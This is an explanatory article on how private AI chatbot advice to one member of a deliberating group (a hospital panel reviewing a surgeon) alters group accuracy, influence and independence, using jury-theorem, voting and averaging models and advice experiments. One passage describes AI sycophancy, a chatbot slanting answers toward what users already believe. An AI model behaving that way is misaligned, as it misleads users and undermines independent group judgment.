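# Private AI advice to one member of a deliberating group: how it changes the group's decision

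## What changes when one member of a group has an AI adviser

A deliberating group is several people who discuss a case and then reach one joint decision, whether by a vote, by consensus or by the ruling of a chair. Examples include juries, tribunals, grant committees and pairs of doctors who read the same X-ray. A panel of three people who must answer yes or no is about the simplest such group. Institutions use several judges because if one makes a mistake, another should catch it. AI systems such as chatbots complicate this because any member can now consult one about the case beforehand, and the rest of the group may never hear about it.

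Suppose the panel belongs to a hospital and has to decide whether a surgeon, suspended after two operations went badly, may operate again. Its members, Anna, Ben and Carla, all have the same file. The night before the hearing, Anna pastes the surgeon's record into a chatbot and asks for an opinion. It replies that the complication rate looks normal and the surgeon is probably safe. Anna is therefore the advised member, the one who has consulted an AI system privately, while Ben and Carla have read only the file.

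Anna's advice is private, meaning that the other members do not see it and may not know it exists. If the hospital had put the same answer in all three folders, the advice would have been shared. Ben and Carla could then have looked for the weak step or decided to ignore the advice, and when Anna repeated a point from it, they would have known where the point came from. With private advice, they hear only Anna. If she mentions that she asked a chatbot but does not show what she typed or what came back, the advice is still private, though Ben and Carla can at least ask about it.

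### From the chatbot to the verdict

The simplest way the advice can change the panel's decision is by changing Anna's vote. Suppose Ben would let the surgeon return, Carla would not, and Anna was leaning towards Carla's view before she opened the chatbot. If the chatbot's answer changes her mind, the panel lets the surgeon return without anyone else having to be persuaded. If Ben and Carla already agree, Anna's change of mind affects the vote count but not the outcome.

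Anna will also share some of the chatbot's arguments and facts with the group, perhaps a published complication rate for this kind of operation. These can change the group's decision even if her own vote stays the same. It is hard to predict whether they will help. Groups often face what psychologists call a hidden profile, a task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. For example, Ben may be the only one who knows that the anesthetist was new. He might mention it if the chatbot's answer prompts Anna to ask about staffing. But if the answer gives her a complete argument in the surgeon's favor, the group could spend the hour on points that were already in everyone's file. And if the published rate is wrong, two more people now believe it because Anna told them.

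Anna also gains standing in the group. She arrives with an ordered list of considerations, speaks first and does not hesitate. Ben, who finds the statistics hard, may conclude that she knows more than he does about surgical outcomes and therefore defer to her, adopting her judgment in place of his own. Deferring to a colleague who knows more is often sensible. But Ben thinks he is relying on Anna's expertise when he is relying partly on a chatbot's output, so he never considers whether he trusts the chatbot.

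### How far the advice moves one person

Researchers use the "weight of advice" to measure how much advice influences one person. It is how far the person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose that before opening the chatbot, Anna estimated a 40 percent chance that the surgeon is safe to return. The chatbot estimates 80 percent, and Anna revises her estimate to 56. She has moved 16 points out of a possible 40, so the weight of advice is 16/40, or 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean she had ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she had adopted the chatbot's estimate.

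The calculation needs Anna's original 40 because it is her independent first judgment, meaning the view a member records before seeing advice or hearing the others. Without it, nobody, including Anna, can work out how much of the 56 came from her own judgment. The formula also has limits. It divides by zero when the advice matches the first estimate, so it can't measure the effect of a chatbot answer that confirmed Anna's 40, even though that answer might well make her more willing to defend it. It needs numbers, so when people answer only yes or no, experimenters have to count how often they switch. It also doesn't show whether the advice was nearer the truth than the first estimate, which determines whether a high weight is good or bad.

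People tend to move less than halfway toward an adviser's opinion. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that respondents put more weight on their own opinion than on the adviser's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32 percent of the way toward advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37 percent toward neutral ones and 48 percent toward those who sounded good. This information about the adviser was the only unique predictor of how far people moved. When two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, splitting the difference works best on average, so 37 percent is a little too low for an equally accurate adviser. It is more surprising that people moved about a third of the way toward advisers they had reason to think poor.

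An experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) comes closer to Anna's position. Its 69 participants forecast quantities in a city-management game, saw numerical advice and then revised their forecasts. In rounds with two AI recommendations, one from an organization's system and one from a personal assistant, participants gave their own first forecasts roughly a third of the weight in their revised ones. The experiment is small, and this result is not directly comparable to the older figures because participants received two recommendations at once.

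The theoretical half of the same paper bears on why it matters that the advice is private. Liu and Sinchaisri model an adviser whose listener may or may not have asked a personal AI. Put Ben in that role. He wants to bring Anna to a particular estimate, and he can guess the chatbot's answer, because he could type in the same question. What he does not know is whether she asked. If he knew that she had, he would lean against the chatbot's answer; if he knew that she had not, he would leave it out of account. One argument cannot suit both situations, so some error remains however well he chooses. In the model the smallest expected squared error Ben can achieve is

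L = (r − s)² × p(1 − p)t² / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p]

where r is the estimate Ben is aiming at, s is the chatbot's answer, p is the probability that Anna consulted it, and t is the chatbot's influence on her relative to Ben's and her own prior view combined. The error is zero when p is 0 and again when p is 1. Take t = 1, so that the chatbot supplies half of Anna's final estimate whenever she uses it. The error is then largest at p = 2/3, and if the chatbot's answer is 30 points away from Ben's target, he misses by about 10 points (the square root of the mean squared error).

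In this model, the harm comes from uncertainty about whether Anna asked the chatbot. If everyone knew that she had, Ben could correct for it completely. But Ben's target can be any answer he likes, including a wrong one, so openness lets colleagues offset the chatbot's influence without guaranteeing that they will move the decision towards the truth. The model also has only one adviser and one decider, with no vote and no third member.

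### What can happen to the group

The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which the group decides correctly. Accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, because a panel with one advised member might do better than the same panel without advice but worse than the chatbot alone. Whether the advice "worked" then depends on which alternative is used for comparison. Measuring accuracy also requires knowing the right answer. If a panel bars a surgeon from operating, no one will ever learn whether the surgeon would have operated safely. Experiments therefore rely heavily on tasks with known answers.

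Homogenization means that members' judgments, reasons or wording become more alike. Ordinary discussion also has this effect, so the relevant evidence is more convergence than an unaided group would show. Homogenization isn't necessarily a fault, since people who all come round to the right answer have also become more alike. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to slant its answers toward what the user already thinks, would be expected to drive people apart by confirming their different views. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that it did push choices apart, but that AI advice on balance brought them closer together. This seems to be partly because of the information in the advice, since in tasks with an objective answer, choices converged more when the AI mentioned a number close to the correct one. The paper also offers a simple model in which two users each consult a sycophantic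 AI and discount its advice because they expect the slant. Both users in that model have the AI, but on the hospital panel only Anna does.

Group polarization is a group's shift, after discussion, further in the direction it already leaned. In politics, "polarization" usually means two camps moving apart. If the panel starts with estimates of 60, 65 and 70 and everyone is at 80 after discussion, it has both polarized and homogenized. If instead Anna goes up to 85 while Carla insists on 20, the members have divided, which needs a separate measure.

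Influence share is the fraction of the group's final judgment that traces back to one member's starting view. Suppose Anna starts at 40, as before, Ben at 50 and Carla at 30. If the panel simply averages their estimates, it lands on 40. After the chatbot moves Anna to 56, the average is a little over 45. Each member's final estimate still counts for a third, but Anna's third now consists of 0.20 from her own starting view and 0.13 from the chatbot. If Ben and Carla partly defer to Anna in discussion, so that her estimate counts for half and theirs for a quarter each, the panel ends on 48. The chatbot's share rises to 0.20, close to Carla's 0.25, even though only Anna has read its answer.

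### When a second judge is a check

Having Carla in the group protects the surgeon and the surgeon's future patients when Anna is wrong and Carla is right. Suppose the chatbot mistakenly counts emergency operations as routine ones, and Anna repeats the mistake. Carla, who is working from the file, may make a mistake of her own, but she has no particular reason to make this one. If they disagree about the complication rate, somebody will probably go back to the record.

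Now suppose Carla also asked the same chatbot at home, told no one, and arrived with the same miscount. Ben thinks his two colleagues reached their view separately, so he treats their agreement as evidence, but both are repeating the chatbot's reading. Correlated errors are mistakes that several judges make because they rely on the same source. A vote does not protect against these errors once the majority shares them.

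A second or third judge therefore counts as a check only if that judge can err separately. This is the condition for meaningful group oversight. It is a good deal weaker than complete independence, which no real panel has: the members read the same file and may have trained in the same wards. It requires only a decent chance that when one of them is wrong, another is not. Nor is it enough by itself. If Carla tossed a coin she would err quite separately from Anna and be useless, and she would be just as useless if she spotted the miscount and said nothing. (The jury theorem, a classic result about majority votes, gives the condition a numerical form.)

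Private advice does not always weaken the check. A chatbot may make different errors from those people make when they read a file. If so, advising one member gives the panel a source of judgment it did not have before, and Ben and Carla can still be right when the chatbot is wrong. They lose that independence if they have consulted the same source or if they defer to Anna. Much of the disagreement about AI in group decisions is about how often that happens.

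### How common uneven access is

The most direct measurement of who has an AI tool among people who work together is already dated. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized field experiment that ran from September 2023 to October 2024 with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of the workers received Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. For the median worker, 11.9 percent of close coworkers, or about one person, had a licence. Licences were rationed at the time, with a limit of 300 per firm, and the figure leaves out other tools such as ChatGPT, which anybody could have used. A tenth of the workers who received Copilot never used it. Workers used it most in video meetings, but the researchers could not observe the content of any work, so their data cannot show whether a meeting decided anything differently.

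The rationing has since ended. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it had over 30 million paid Copilot seats. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysis firm, put that at roughly 7 percent of the commercial customer base for Microsoft's office software. This figure averages over whole companies, some of which license most of their office staff, and it doesn't provide a within-team share to compare with the 11.9 percent.

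According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 32 percent of US employees were using AI at work at least a few times a week in August 2026. If three employees were drawn at random, the chance of getting at least one frequent user and at least one who is not would be about 65 percent, and the chance of getting exactly one frequent user would be 44 percent. Real panels are probably less mixed, since colleagues share an industry and daily use ranges from 8 percent in the lowest industry to 44 percent in technology. Even so, use can be uneven across teams inside one technology firm. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) reports interviews at a software company where, across the ten teams that answered the standard questionnaire, the share of frequent users ranged from one in five to five in seven. An eleventh team had 31 out of 33, but Verì reports it separately because it answered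 an earlier questionnaire with different questions and frequency labels. The teams were small and the interviewees were whoever was available and willing, so the exact proportions mean little.

Group members may not know that a colleague uses AI. *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (2026), a case study, found that employees used different tools and rarely discussed their AI use systematically. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), a survey of 152 people, quotes an engineer who wrote that "most of us reach for the AI first before a teammate." Some people hide their use deliberately. In Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), which covers 47 countries, 57 percent of employees said that they hid their use of AI and presented its work as their own. The question was about work in general, so the figure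 doesn't estimate how many panel members would hide their use of a chatbot, but the motives for hiding it also apply to panels. EMARKETER's *AI at work* reports a 2025 survey by the software vendor Ivanti in which, among office workers who did not disclose their use, 36 percent liked having a "secret advantage" and 27 percent blamed impostor syndrome and not wanting people to question their abilities. Anna could have either motive, since her standing with Ben and Carla depends partly on their believing that she did the preparation herself.

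## Formal models of votes and discussion

How far Anna's chatbot can change the verdict depends partly on how the panel turns three opinions into one decision. Mathematicians and economists model this in two simple ways. In voting models, members form a view and then vote, while in averaging models they talk, and each moves partway toward the others until they agree. Most of these models are older than chatbots, but it is easy to add a private adviser that either changes how often one member is right or makes several members wrong at the same time.

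### The jury theorem

The oldest result is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. It applies to a group that decides by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Every member has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. Members also err independently, so learning that one is wrong tells you nothing about whether another is. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

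Say that Anna, Ben and Carla, working from the file alone, are each right about 60 percent of surgeons. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

So the panel gets about 65 percent of cases right, compared with 60 percent for one member alone. Five such members would get 68 percent. These gains are modest, and reaching the near-certainty in the theorem would take far more people than any hospital panel would have.

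Independence is the first assumption that real panels violate, because members share a file and often their training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that anything members share can mislead them together, even if they never talk. Suppose three quarters of the hospital's files are straightforward, and each member judges 70 percent of those correctly. The rest are misleading, perhaps because a run of very sick patients makes a good surgeon look bad, and each member judges only 30 percent of those correctly. Individual accuracy is still 60 percent overall. A majority of three gets 64.2 percent right, only slightly less than before. But a panel of thousands would get nearly all the straightforward files right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy could never exceed 75 percent.

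With a panel of three, the shared file reduces accuracy only slightly on average. The harm comes mainly from the misleading files, where the majority is right only 22 percent of the time. A chatbot would help most with these cases, provided the same files did not mislead it. If its advice made Anna right in 90 percent of the misleading cases, the panel would get 47 percent of them right. If the same run of sick patients misleads the chatbot too, its advice does not help the panel.

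The theorem also requires a correct answer that does not depend on how the panel votes. The question of whether this surgeon's patients would suffer unusual harm has such an answer, but the question of how much risk a hospital should accept may not. Panels often decide both at once.

### When one member becomes more accurate

Now let the chatbot raise Anna's accuracy to 90 percent while Ben and Carla stay at 60. Her vote makes a difference only when the other two split, which happens with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. They are both right with probability 0.36, so the panel's accuracy is

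0.36 + 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.792

Anna's accuracy has improved by 30 points and the panel's by a little over 14. Bad advice is diluted in the same proportion. If the chatbot lowered her accuracy to 30 percent, the panel's would fall by the same 14 points, to 50.4 percent.

But 79 percent is less accurate than Anna would be alone. Ben and Carla correct her mistake in the 3.6 percent of cases where she is wrong and they are both right, but they outvote her in the 14.4 percent where she is right and they are both wrong. If only accuracy matters, they should vote with her.

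If she is right with probability a, the group is right with probability a when it defers to her and 0.36 + 0.48a when the members vote separately. Deferring is therefore better when a is above 0.36/0.52, or about 0.692. This threshold follows from a general rule. If a member is right with probability p, the best weight for that member's vote is proportional to the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). *Are Two Better than One?* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 2017) cites an earlier result that a majority of three beats the best member alone if any two of these weights add up to more than the third. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds. Ben and Carla each have odds of 1.5 to 1 of being right, which multiply to 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.692.

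The threshold rises quickly as the colleagues improve. If Ben and Carla were each right 70 percent of the time, Anna would have to be right 84.5 percent of the time before they should defer to her. If they were each right 80 percent of the time, she would have to be right 94.1 percent of the time. If Anna is right 90 percent of the time, having the other two vote is worthwhile only when each of them is right more than 75 percent of the time.

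All this assumes that somebody knows how accurate each member is. If they did, equal votes would seldom be best. *Expert Rule versus Majority Rule* reports simulations by Nitzan and Paroush in which five members had accuracies drawn at random between 50 and 100 percent. Equal votes were the best possible rule in only 2.2 percent of the draws, and following the most accurate member alone was best in 19.9 percent. Usually the best rule lay between the two. A panel can rarely use such a rule, because it cannot tell who its most accurate member is. Private advice makes this harder, because even if Ben and Carla have years of experience with Anna's judgment, they have seen it only without the chatbot.

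### When members follow the same model

Suppose Carla also asks the chatbot, and both she and Anna vote as it suggests. Their two votes are a majority, so the panel is right exactly when the chatbot is, however Ben votes. If the chatbot is right 60 percent of the time, the panel's accuracy falls from 64.8 percent, when only Anna followed the chatbot, to 60 percent. If the chatbot is right 90 percent of the time, the panel's accuracy rises from 79.2 percent to 90 percent. The break-even point is again 0.692, because Carla's vote has the same effect as if she had deferred to Anna.

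So a panel can become more accurate on average by giving up its ability to overrule the chatbot. When only Anna follows the chatbot and it is wrong, Ben and Carla still overrule it 36 percent of the time. When Carla follows it too, Ben is always outvoted. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would see an improvement. The loss would show up if the chatbot kept failing on one type of case, such as surgeons who take on emergencies, because every panel that relied on it would then make the same mistake.

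People don't usually copy an adviser every time. Voting theorists model partial copying with an "opinion leader", an outside source that each voter follows with some probability and otherwise ignores. Karge (2026) shows in *Bridging Dependence* that when the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the probability that a voter follows the leader. If each voter follows the leader half the time, the correlation is 0.25.

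In a small panel, the chatbot's accuracy matters much more than how similar it makes the members' votes. Three members who are each right 60 percent of the time on their own reach the right majority decision 64.8 percent of the time. If each member copies the chatbot in half of their cases, the panel's accuracy falls to 62.4 percent when the chatbot is right 60 percent of the time, but rises to 82.8 percent when it is right 90 percent of the time. With the more accurate chatbot, each member is right 75 percent of the time. Three independent members with that accuracy would reach 84.4 percent, so the correlation lowers the panel's accuracy by less than two points, and the panel still gains 18 points overall.

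In a large group the balance is different. Suppose thousands of voters would each be right 60 percent of the time on their own, and each copies the chatbot one time in five. When the chatbot is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. That is under one half, so the majority is almost always wrong too. The tipping point for these voters is copying one time in six, which by Karge's conversion is a correlation of only about 0.03. In the 1990s Krishna Ladha approached the problem without a leader, by limiting the average correlation between votes. If that correlation is low enough, the majority in a very large group is still almost certain to be right.

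These results offer a committee little practical help. Karge gives a formula for the lowest accuracy a group can have, given its size, its members' competence and the leader's influence. For 100 fairly competent voters who choose among five options and each follow a leader a tenth of the time, the guaranteed minimum is 48 percent. For the hospital panel with no leader, the formula guarantees only about 6 percent, though the panel's true accuracy is 64.8 percent. The opinion-leader model also assumes that people copy the leader at random. Real members would presumably rely on a chatbot most in the cases that confuse them, where its mistakes may be hardest for anyone to spot.

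### What the voting rule changes

Some panels use a rule other than majority vote. Suppose each member votes either to bar the surgeon or to clear them. Under a "one alarm suffices" rule, the panel bars the surgeon if any member votes to. Some breast-screening programs use this rule when two readers examine an X-ray. Under a unanimity rule, the panel bars the surgeon only if all three members vote to. Ben and Carla are each right 60 percent of the time, whether the surgeon is safe or unsafe.

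| Rule for barring a surgeon | Anna's vote decides, unsafe surgeon | Anna's vote decides, safe surgeon | Colleagues correct her mistaken vote to clear | Colleagues correct her mistaken vote to bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote is enough | 16% | 36% | 84% | 0% |
| Majority | 48% | 48% | 36% | 36% |
| All three must agree | 36% | 16% | 0% | 84% |

Anna's vote decides the outcome most often under majority rule. It decides less often if a single vote can bar a surgeon or if barring one takes all three votes, but she can bar a surgeon on her own under the first of these rules and clear one on her own under the second.

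The safest rule therefore depends on the kind of mistake the chatbot makes. In the running example, it miscounts emergency operations and reassures Anna about a surgeon who may be dangerous. If one vote is enough to bar, Ben or Carla will catch that mistake 84 percent of the time. Even if Carla has followed the same chatbot, Ben alone will catch it 60 percent of the time, whereas under majority rule Anna and Carla would outvote him. But the one-vote rule also bars most safe surgeons. With no chatbot and three members who are each right 60 percent of the time, it clears only 22 of every 100. A chatbot that raised false alarms would make that worse, because Anna's colleagues could not overrule her vote to bar.

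The table assumes that members vote the same way under every rule. A member who thinks about when a vote can matter might not.

### Voting with the others in mind

Suppose the surgeon is barred only if all three vote to bar. Ben has read the file and thinks the surgeon is probably safe. His vote can change the outcome only if Anna and Carla have both voted to bar, because otherwise the surgeon is cleared however he votes. In that case, two of the three readings suggest that the surgeon is unsafe. If all three readers are equally accurate, and safe and unsafe surgeons are equally common, the probability that the surgeon is unsafe is 60 percent. Ben should therefore vote to bar, against his own reading.

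If everyone reasoned like this, votes would carry no information, and the unanimity rule would no longer protect safe surgeons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same reasoning in a nine-member jury under majority rule and points out that it undercuts itself, since each juror assumes that the others are voting sincerely. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of voting strategies in which no voter gains by changing strategy alone. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) summarizes earlier results showing that under other rules there are equilibria in which large groups almost never err, but under unanimity a fixed chance of error remains however large the group.

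The same reasoning can lead a badly informed member to abstain. In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) set out to explain why people already in the polling booth leave parts of the ballot blank. In their example, voters choose between keeping things as they are and adopting a new policy whose cost is either high or low. Everyone wants the policy if the cost is low but not if it is high. At least one voter knows the cost, while the others know only that it has a 90 percent chance of being high.

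The uninformed voters should abstain, even though voting against the policy seems the obvious choice. If they all vote against it, one such vote can matter only when somebody else has voted in favor. Only people who know that the cost is low would do that, so an uninformed vote against the policy changes the result only when it is a mistake. If all the uninformed vote in favor instead, each of them would rather switch back. If the other uninformed voters abstain, one more uninformed vote can only cancel the vote of a single person who knows the cost. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove more generally that an uninformed voter who is indifferent between the two options does strictly better by abstaining, even when voting costs nothing. Large electorates that behave this way almost always choose the winner that fully informed voters would have chosen.

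The uninformed voters in this example don't have to know who the informed ones are, only that they exist and will vote. The example would therefore fit a panel in which one member has a hidden source of good information. But Ben and Carla have read the file, so they know something too. With Anna at 90 percent and the other two at 60, the panel is right 79.2 percent of the time if all three vote on their own judgment, and 90 percent of the time if Ben and Carla both abstain or both vote with Anna. If only Ben abstains, accuracy falls to 75 percent, because the panel sometimes ties one to one and has to toss a coin. Ben and Carla each do best by voting if the other votes and abstaining if the other abstains, so both arrangements are equilibria. They would have to agree on the better one, which would mean talking about how much they trust Anna.

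Her colleagues would also have to judge her accuracy correctly. If the chatbot has not helped and she is still at 60 percent, deferring to her lowers the panel's accuracy from 64.8 percent to 60, a loss of about 5 points. If she is at 90 percent, deferring gains about 11 points. Deferring makes sense if her colleagues think there is more than a 31 percent chance that the chatbot has made her that good. Someone who knew what she had asked and how well the chatbot does on such questions could estimate that chance, but Ben can't because he has not heard of the chatbot.

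*Aggregating Information by Voting* extends the swing voter's curse to voters with many levels of expertise and finds that some with below-average expertise may still vote. It also finds that this level of participation is optimal, even though the group never uses what the abstainers know. Measuring how many people actually defer to more expert voters in this way takes laboratory experiments.

To abstain sensibly, voters need to know how reliable they are, as well as how reliable others are. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, models voters who learn their own reliability from feedback. Each voter judges a series of practice cases, learns after each one whether the judgment was right, and votes in the final case only if sufficiently confident of being better than a coin toss. Someone who starts with no idea of their own reliability and gets three out of five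 right should be about 65 percent confident, which is enough to vote if the threshold is 50 percent but not if it is 75 percent. Karge prefers this to letting people delegate their votes to someone they trust, because a few people can end up holding many of the votes, and the group then loses the benefit of having many judges.

A hospital panel would struggle to run the practice phase, because it gets no feedback on the surgeons it bars. Even where feedback exists, Anna's record from before she had the chatbot is weak evidence of how well she will do with it, and her record with the chatbot may go out of date when the company changes the model.

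Han and colleagues make the most optimistic claim about strategic voters. They show that if voters can coordinate in groups, every equilibrium in a very large electorate leads to the choice that the majority would make if it knew the truth. Their model assumes that voters receive separate pieces of evidence, which are independent once the truth is fixed, so it does not cover two members who use the same chatbot. It also assumes that voters cannot discuss their evidence before voting, which excludes any panel that holds a hearing.

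### Counting the same evidence twice

People often learn how others will vote before they make up their own minds. Suppose Ben has no view yet and hears that Anna and Carla, who he knows are each right 90 percent of the time, both think the surgeon is safe. The odds that they are right are 81 to 1 (9 × 9) if they reached their views separately, but only 9 to 1 if both are repeating the same chatbot. If they are repeating the chatbot and Ben assumes they judged separately, he will think there is about a 1 percent chance that they are wrong, when the chance is really 10 percent.

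Psychologists and economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for it by asking people to form estimates from several signals. In one condition the signals overlapped, so people who naively added them up counted some information more than once. Their measure of neglect is 0 for a person who fully corrects for the overlap and 1 for a person who ignores it. The median was 0.68 among 47 people who saw overlapping signals and 0.05 among 47 who saw separate ones. With higher stakes, the median was still 0.65. In a simpler version of the problem it fell to 0, although individuals still varied a great deal.

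That last result is encouraging for shared advice. If the hospital puts the same chatbot answer in all three folders, the overlap is about as simple as it could be, and people have a fair chance of allowing for it. With private advice, Ben is in a worse position than the people in the experiment, who were told where the signals came from but failed to use the information. Ben hasn't been told, so he would count the chatbot's answer twice even if he reasoned perfectly.

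When panel members rely on the same source, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Three independent members who are each right 60 percent of the time are unanimous in 28 percent of cases, and right in 77 percent of those. If Anna and Carla both copy a chatbot that is also right 60 percent of the time, the panel is unanimous in 52 percent of cases, and right in 69 percent of those. To an outside observer, the panel would seem to have become better at reaching consensus.

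Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, study how much disagreement a user should expect when putting one question to several AI systems, even if nothing has gone wrong. They count the advisers as visibly divided if at least two are on each side. With 20 independent advisers, each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999 percent of cases, yet the user sees a division in about 61 percent of them.

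As the number of advisers grows, both a correct majority and a visible division become nearly certain. Which approaches certainty faster depends on whether the advisers' accuracy is above or below 80 percent. Below 80 percent, divisions eventually become more common than correct majorities. This first happens with 14 advisers at 70 percent accuracy and with six at 60 percent. A division is still informative. When 14 advisers at 70 percent split eight to six, the majority is right with probability 84.5 percent, compared with 93.8 percent before anyone saw the votes, so a user who becomes less confident is reasoning correctly.

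When advisers err independently, their disagreement gives the user some warning. If their errors are correlated, they can all be wrong together, which looks the same to the user as all being right. Sasahara and colleagues suggest checking whether a group of advisers disagrees less often than an independent group would, and treating that as a sign of dependence. A hospital could also try this on its panels' votes, but it would need many cases and would have to allow for easy ones, on which independent people agree too. But frequent disagreement doesn't prove independence. Sasahara and colleagues cite measurements in which pairs of leading AI models of similar accuracy disagreed on 16 to 38 percent of multiple-choice questions. Those rates depend partly on the number of answer choices and partly on training data the models share.

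### Discussion as repeated averaging

In the voting models, the chatbot influences Ben only if he defers or copies. But most panels talk before they vote, and during that discussion he can gradually adopt its view. The standard model of this goes back to the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974. Each member starts with an estimate and, in every round, replaces it with a weighted average of everyone's current estimates, including their own. The weights stay the same from round to round. Under mild conditions, the estimates converge to the same number.

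In the hospital example, after Anna has seen the chatbot's answer, she puts the chance that the surgeon is safe at 56 percent, Ben at 50 and Carla at 30. Anna is now sure of herself, so she gives her own view a weight of 0.8 and each colleague's 0.1. Ben and Carla are impressed, so each gives Anna's view 0.5, their own 0.25 and the other's 0.25. After one round of averaging with these weights, Anna is at 52.8 percent and both colleagues are at 48. After two rounds, she is at 51.8 and they are at 50.4. All three eventually settle at 51.4. The weights therefore change the verdict of a panel that clears surgeons at 50 percent or above, since the plain average of the initial estimates is only 45.3.

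Anna's influence share, s, can be calculated without running the rounds. It must stay the same from one round to the next. In each round she keeps 0.8 of her own share and gains half of everyone else's, so s = 0.8s + 0.5(1 − s).

s = 0.8s + 0.5(1 − s), which gives s = 5/7

Anna's judgment of 56 has a weight of 5/7 in the panel's final judgment, and Ben's and Carla's judgments have 1/7 each. Anna reached 56 by giving a weight of 0.6 to her own first view and 0.4 to the chatbot's. So 3/7 of the final judgment comes from Anna's first view and 2/7 from the chatbot, which has twice the influence of Carla, who was at the hearing.

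Is that too much? It depends on how large Anna's errors are. Suppose each colleague's estimate has an error variance (the average squared error of an unbiased estimate) of 1, Anna's has a variance of v, and all the errors are independent. The variance of the panel's final estimate is then

(25v + 1 + 1)/49 with Anna's influence at 5/7, and (v + 1 + 1)/9 with equal influence

The unequal panel is more accurate only if v is below 5/11, which means Anna's variance must be less than about 45% of each colleague's. A member's ideal influence is proportional to one over their variance, so 5/7 is exactly right for Anna when v is 0.2. If v is between 0.2 and 0.45, her colleagues trust her too much, but the panel is still more accurate than if they weighted everyone equally. If v is below 1/12, they trust her so little that her estimate alone would be more accurate than the panel's.

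Anna's influence wouldn't shrink in a larger group if the others treated her the same way, because the equation for s doesn't include the number of colleagues. On a committee of a thousand in which she gives herself a weight of 0.8 and everyone else gives her 0.5, she still has 5/7 of the influence, so averaging can't remove her errors. More generally, Golub and Jackson (2010) prove in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that when members start with independent, noisy estimates and average repeatedly, a growing group converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero.

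Jackson and Golub's *Naïve Learning in Social Networks* examines how influence changes when people redistribute their trust. In the hospital case, if Anna gives her own view a weight of a and each colleague gives it a weight of b, her share of influence is b/(b + 1 − a). Her share would fall to one half if Ben and Carla learned about the chatbot and cut b from 0.5 to 0.2, or if they trusted her as before but she lowered a to 0.5. Her influence rises with both a and b, so a chatbot that makes her harder to persuade can increase it even if her colleagues trust her no more than before.

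The result also depends on who starts with an opinion. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) changes the averaging model so that some people begin without one. When very few people have an opinion, the group can end up reflecting a single person's starting view, even in a network that would have averaged well if everyone had started with one. The paper calls this a "belief dictatorship". Something like it would happen if Anna spent ten minutes with a chatbot and no one else on the panel prepared.

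Members may also misstate their opinions. In a version by Buechel, Hellmann and Kloessner (2014), people shift what they say toward or away from their neighbors' opinions. Those who conform more have less influence on the group's final opinion. Such misreporting does not necessarily make the group less accurate. It can even make the group more accurate, presumably when the people who conform would otherwise have had too much influence.

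The averaging model treats a discussion as an exchange of numbers with fixed weights, but real discussions differ in several ways. Weights can change, as when Ben trusts Anna less after seeing her misread a table. An average also always lies between the lowest and highest starting estimates, so in the model a panel that begins at 60, 65 and 70 can't finish at 80, which rules out group polarization. The model also leaves out the reasons people give. If Ben mentions that the anesthetist was new, all three might drop to 20 at once, below where any of them began, but the model includes only his estimate of 50 and its small weight.

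## Experiments on advice and expertise in human groups

The models depend on how far people move toward advice, how often a member mentions something nobody else knows, and how readily the others defer to whoever seems best informed. Only experiments can supply these quantities, and psychologists and economists were measuring them long before chatbots existed, mostly by giving students tasks with known answers. Predictions about private AI advice draw on those results, so it matters how closely the experiments resemble Anna's situation.

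### Advice to one person and advice to a pair

Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced the usual design for experiments on advice, the judge-adviser system, in 1995. One person, the judge, makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then decides the final answer alone. In 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger named judges' tendency to move less than halfway toward the adviser's estimate "egocentric discounting". They suggested that it happens because judges know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. A chatbot gives reasons along with its answer, so a group member may discount its advice less than these judges discounted their advisers' estimates.

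In experiments on advice, the person who receives it nearly always works alone. Minson and Mueller (2012), in *The Cost of Collaboration*, compared individuals with pairs who had to agree on an estimate. Individuals gave other participants' estimates a weight of about 32 percent, and pairs about 20 percent. The pairs were more confident in their own estimates but no better at judging whether they or the adviser had come closer. If they had given the advice as much weight as individuals did, their final estimates would have been significantly more accurate.

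Other psychologists objected that pairs should move less toward advice than individuals do. A pair's estimate already contains two opinions, so if all three people are equally good and err independently, the adviser should get a third of the weight, compared with half when there is a single judge. A pair should therefore move two thirds as far as an individual, which is roughly what Minson and Mueller's pairs did. Minson and Mueller replied that the members of each pair had started talking right away, so their opinions were not independent, and that the joint estimates were no more accurate than one person's.

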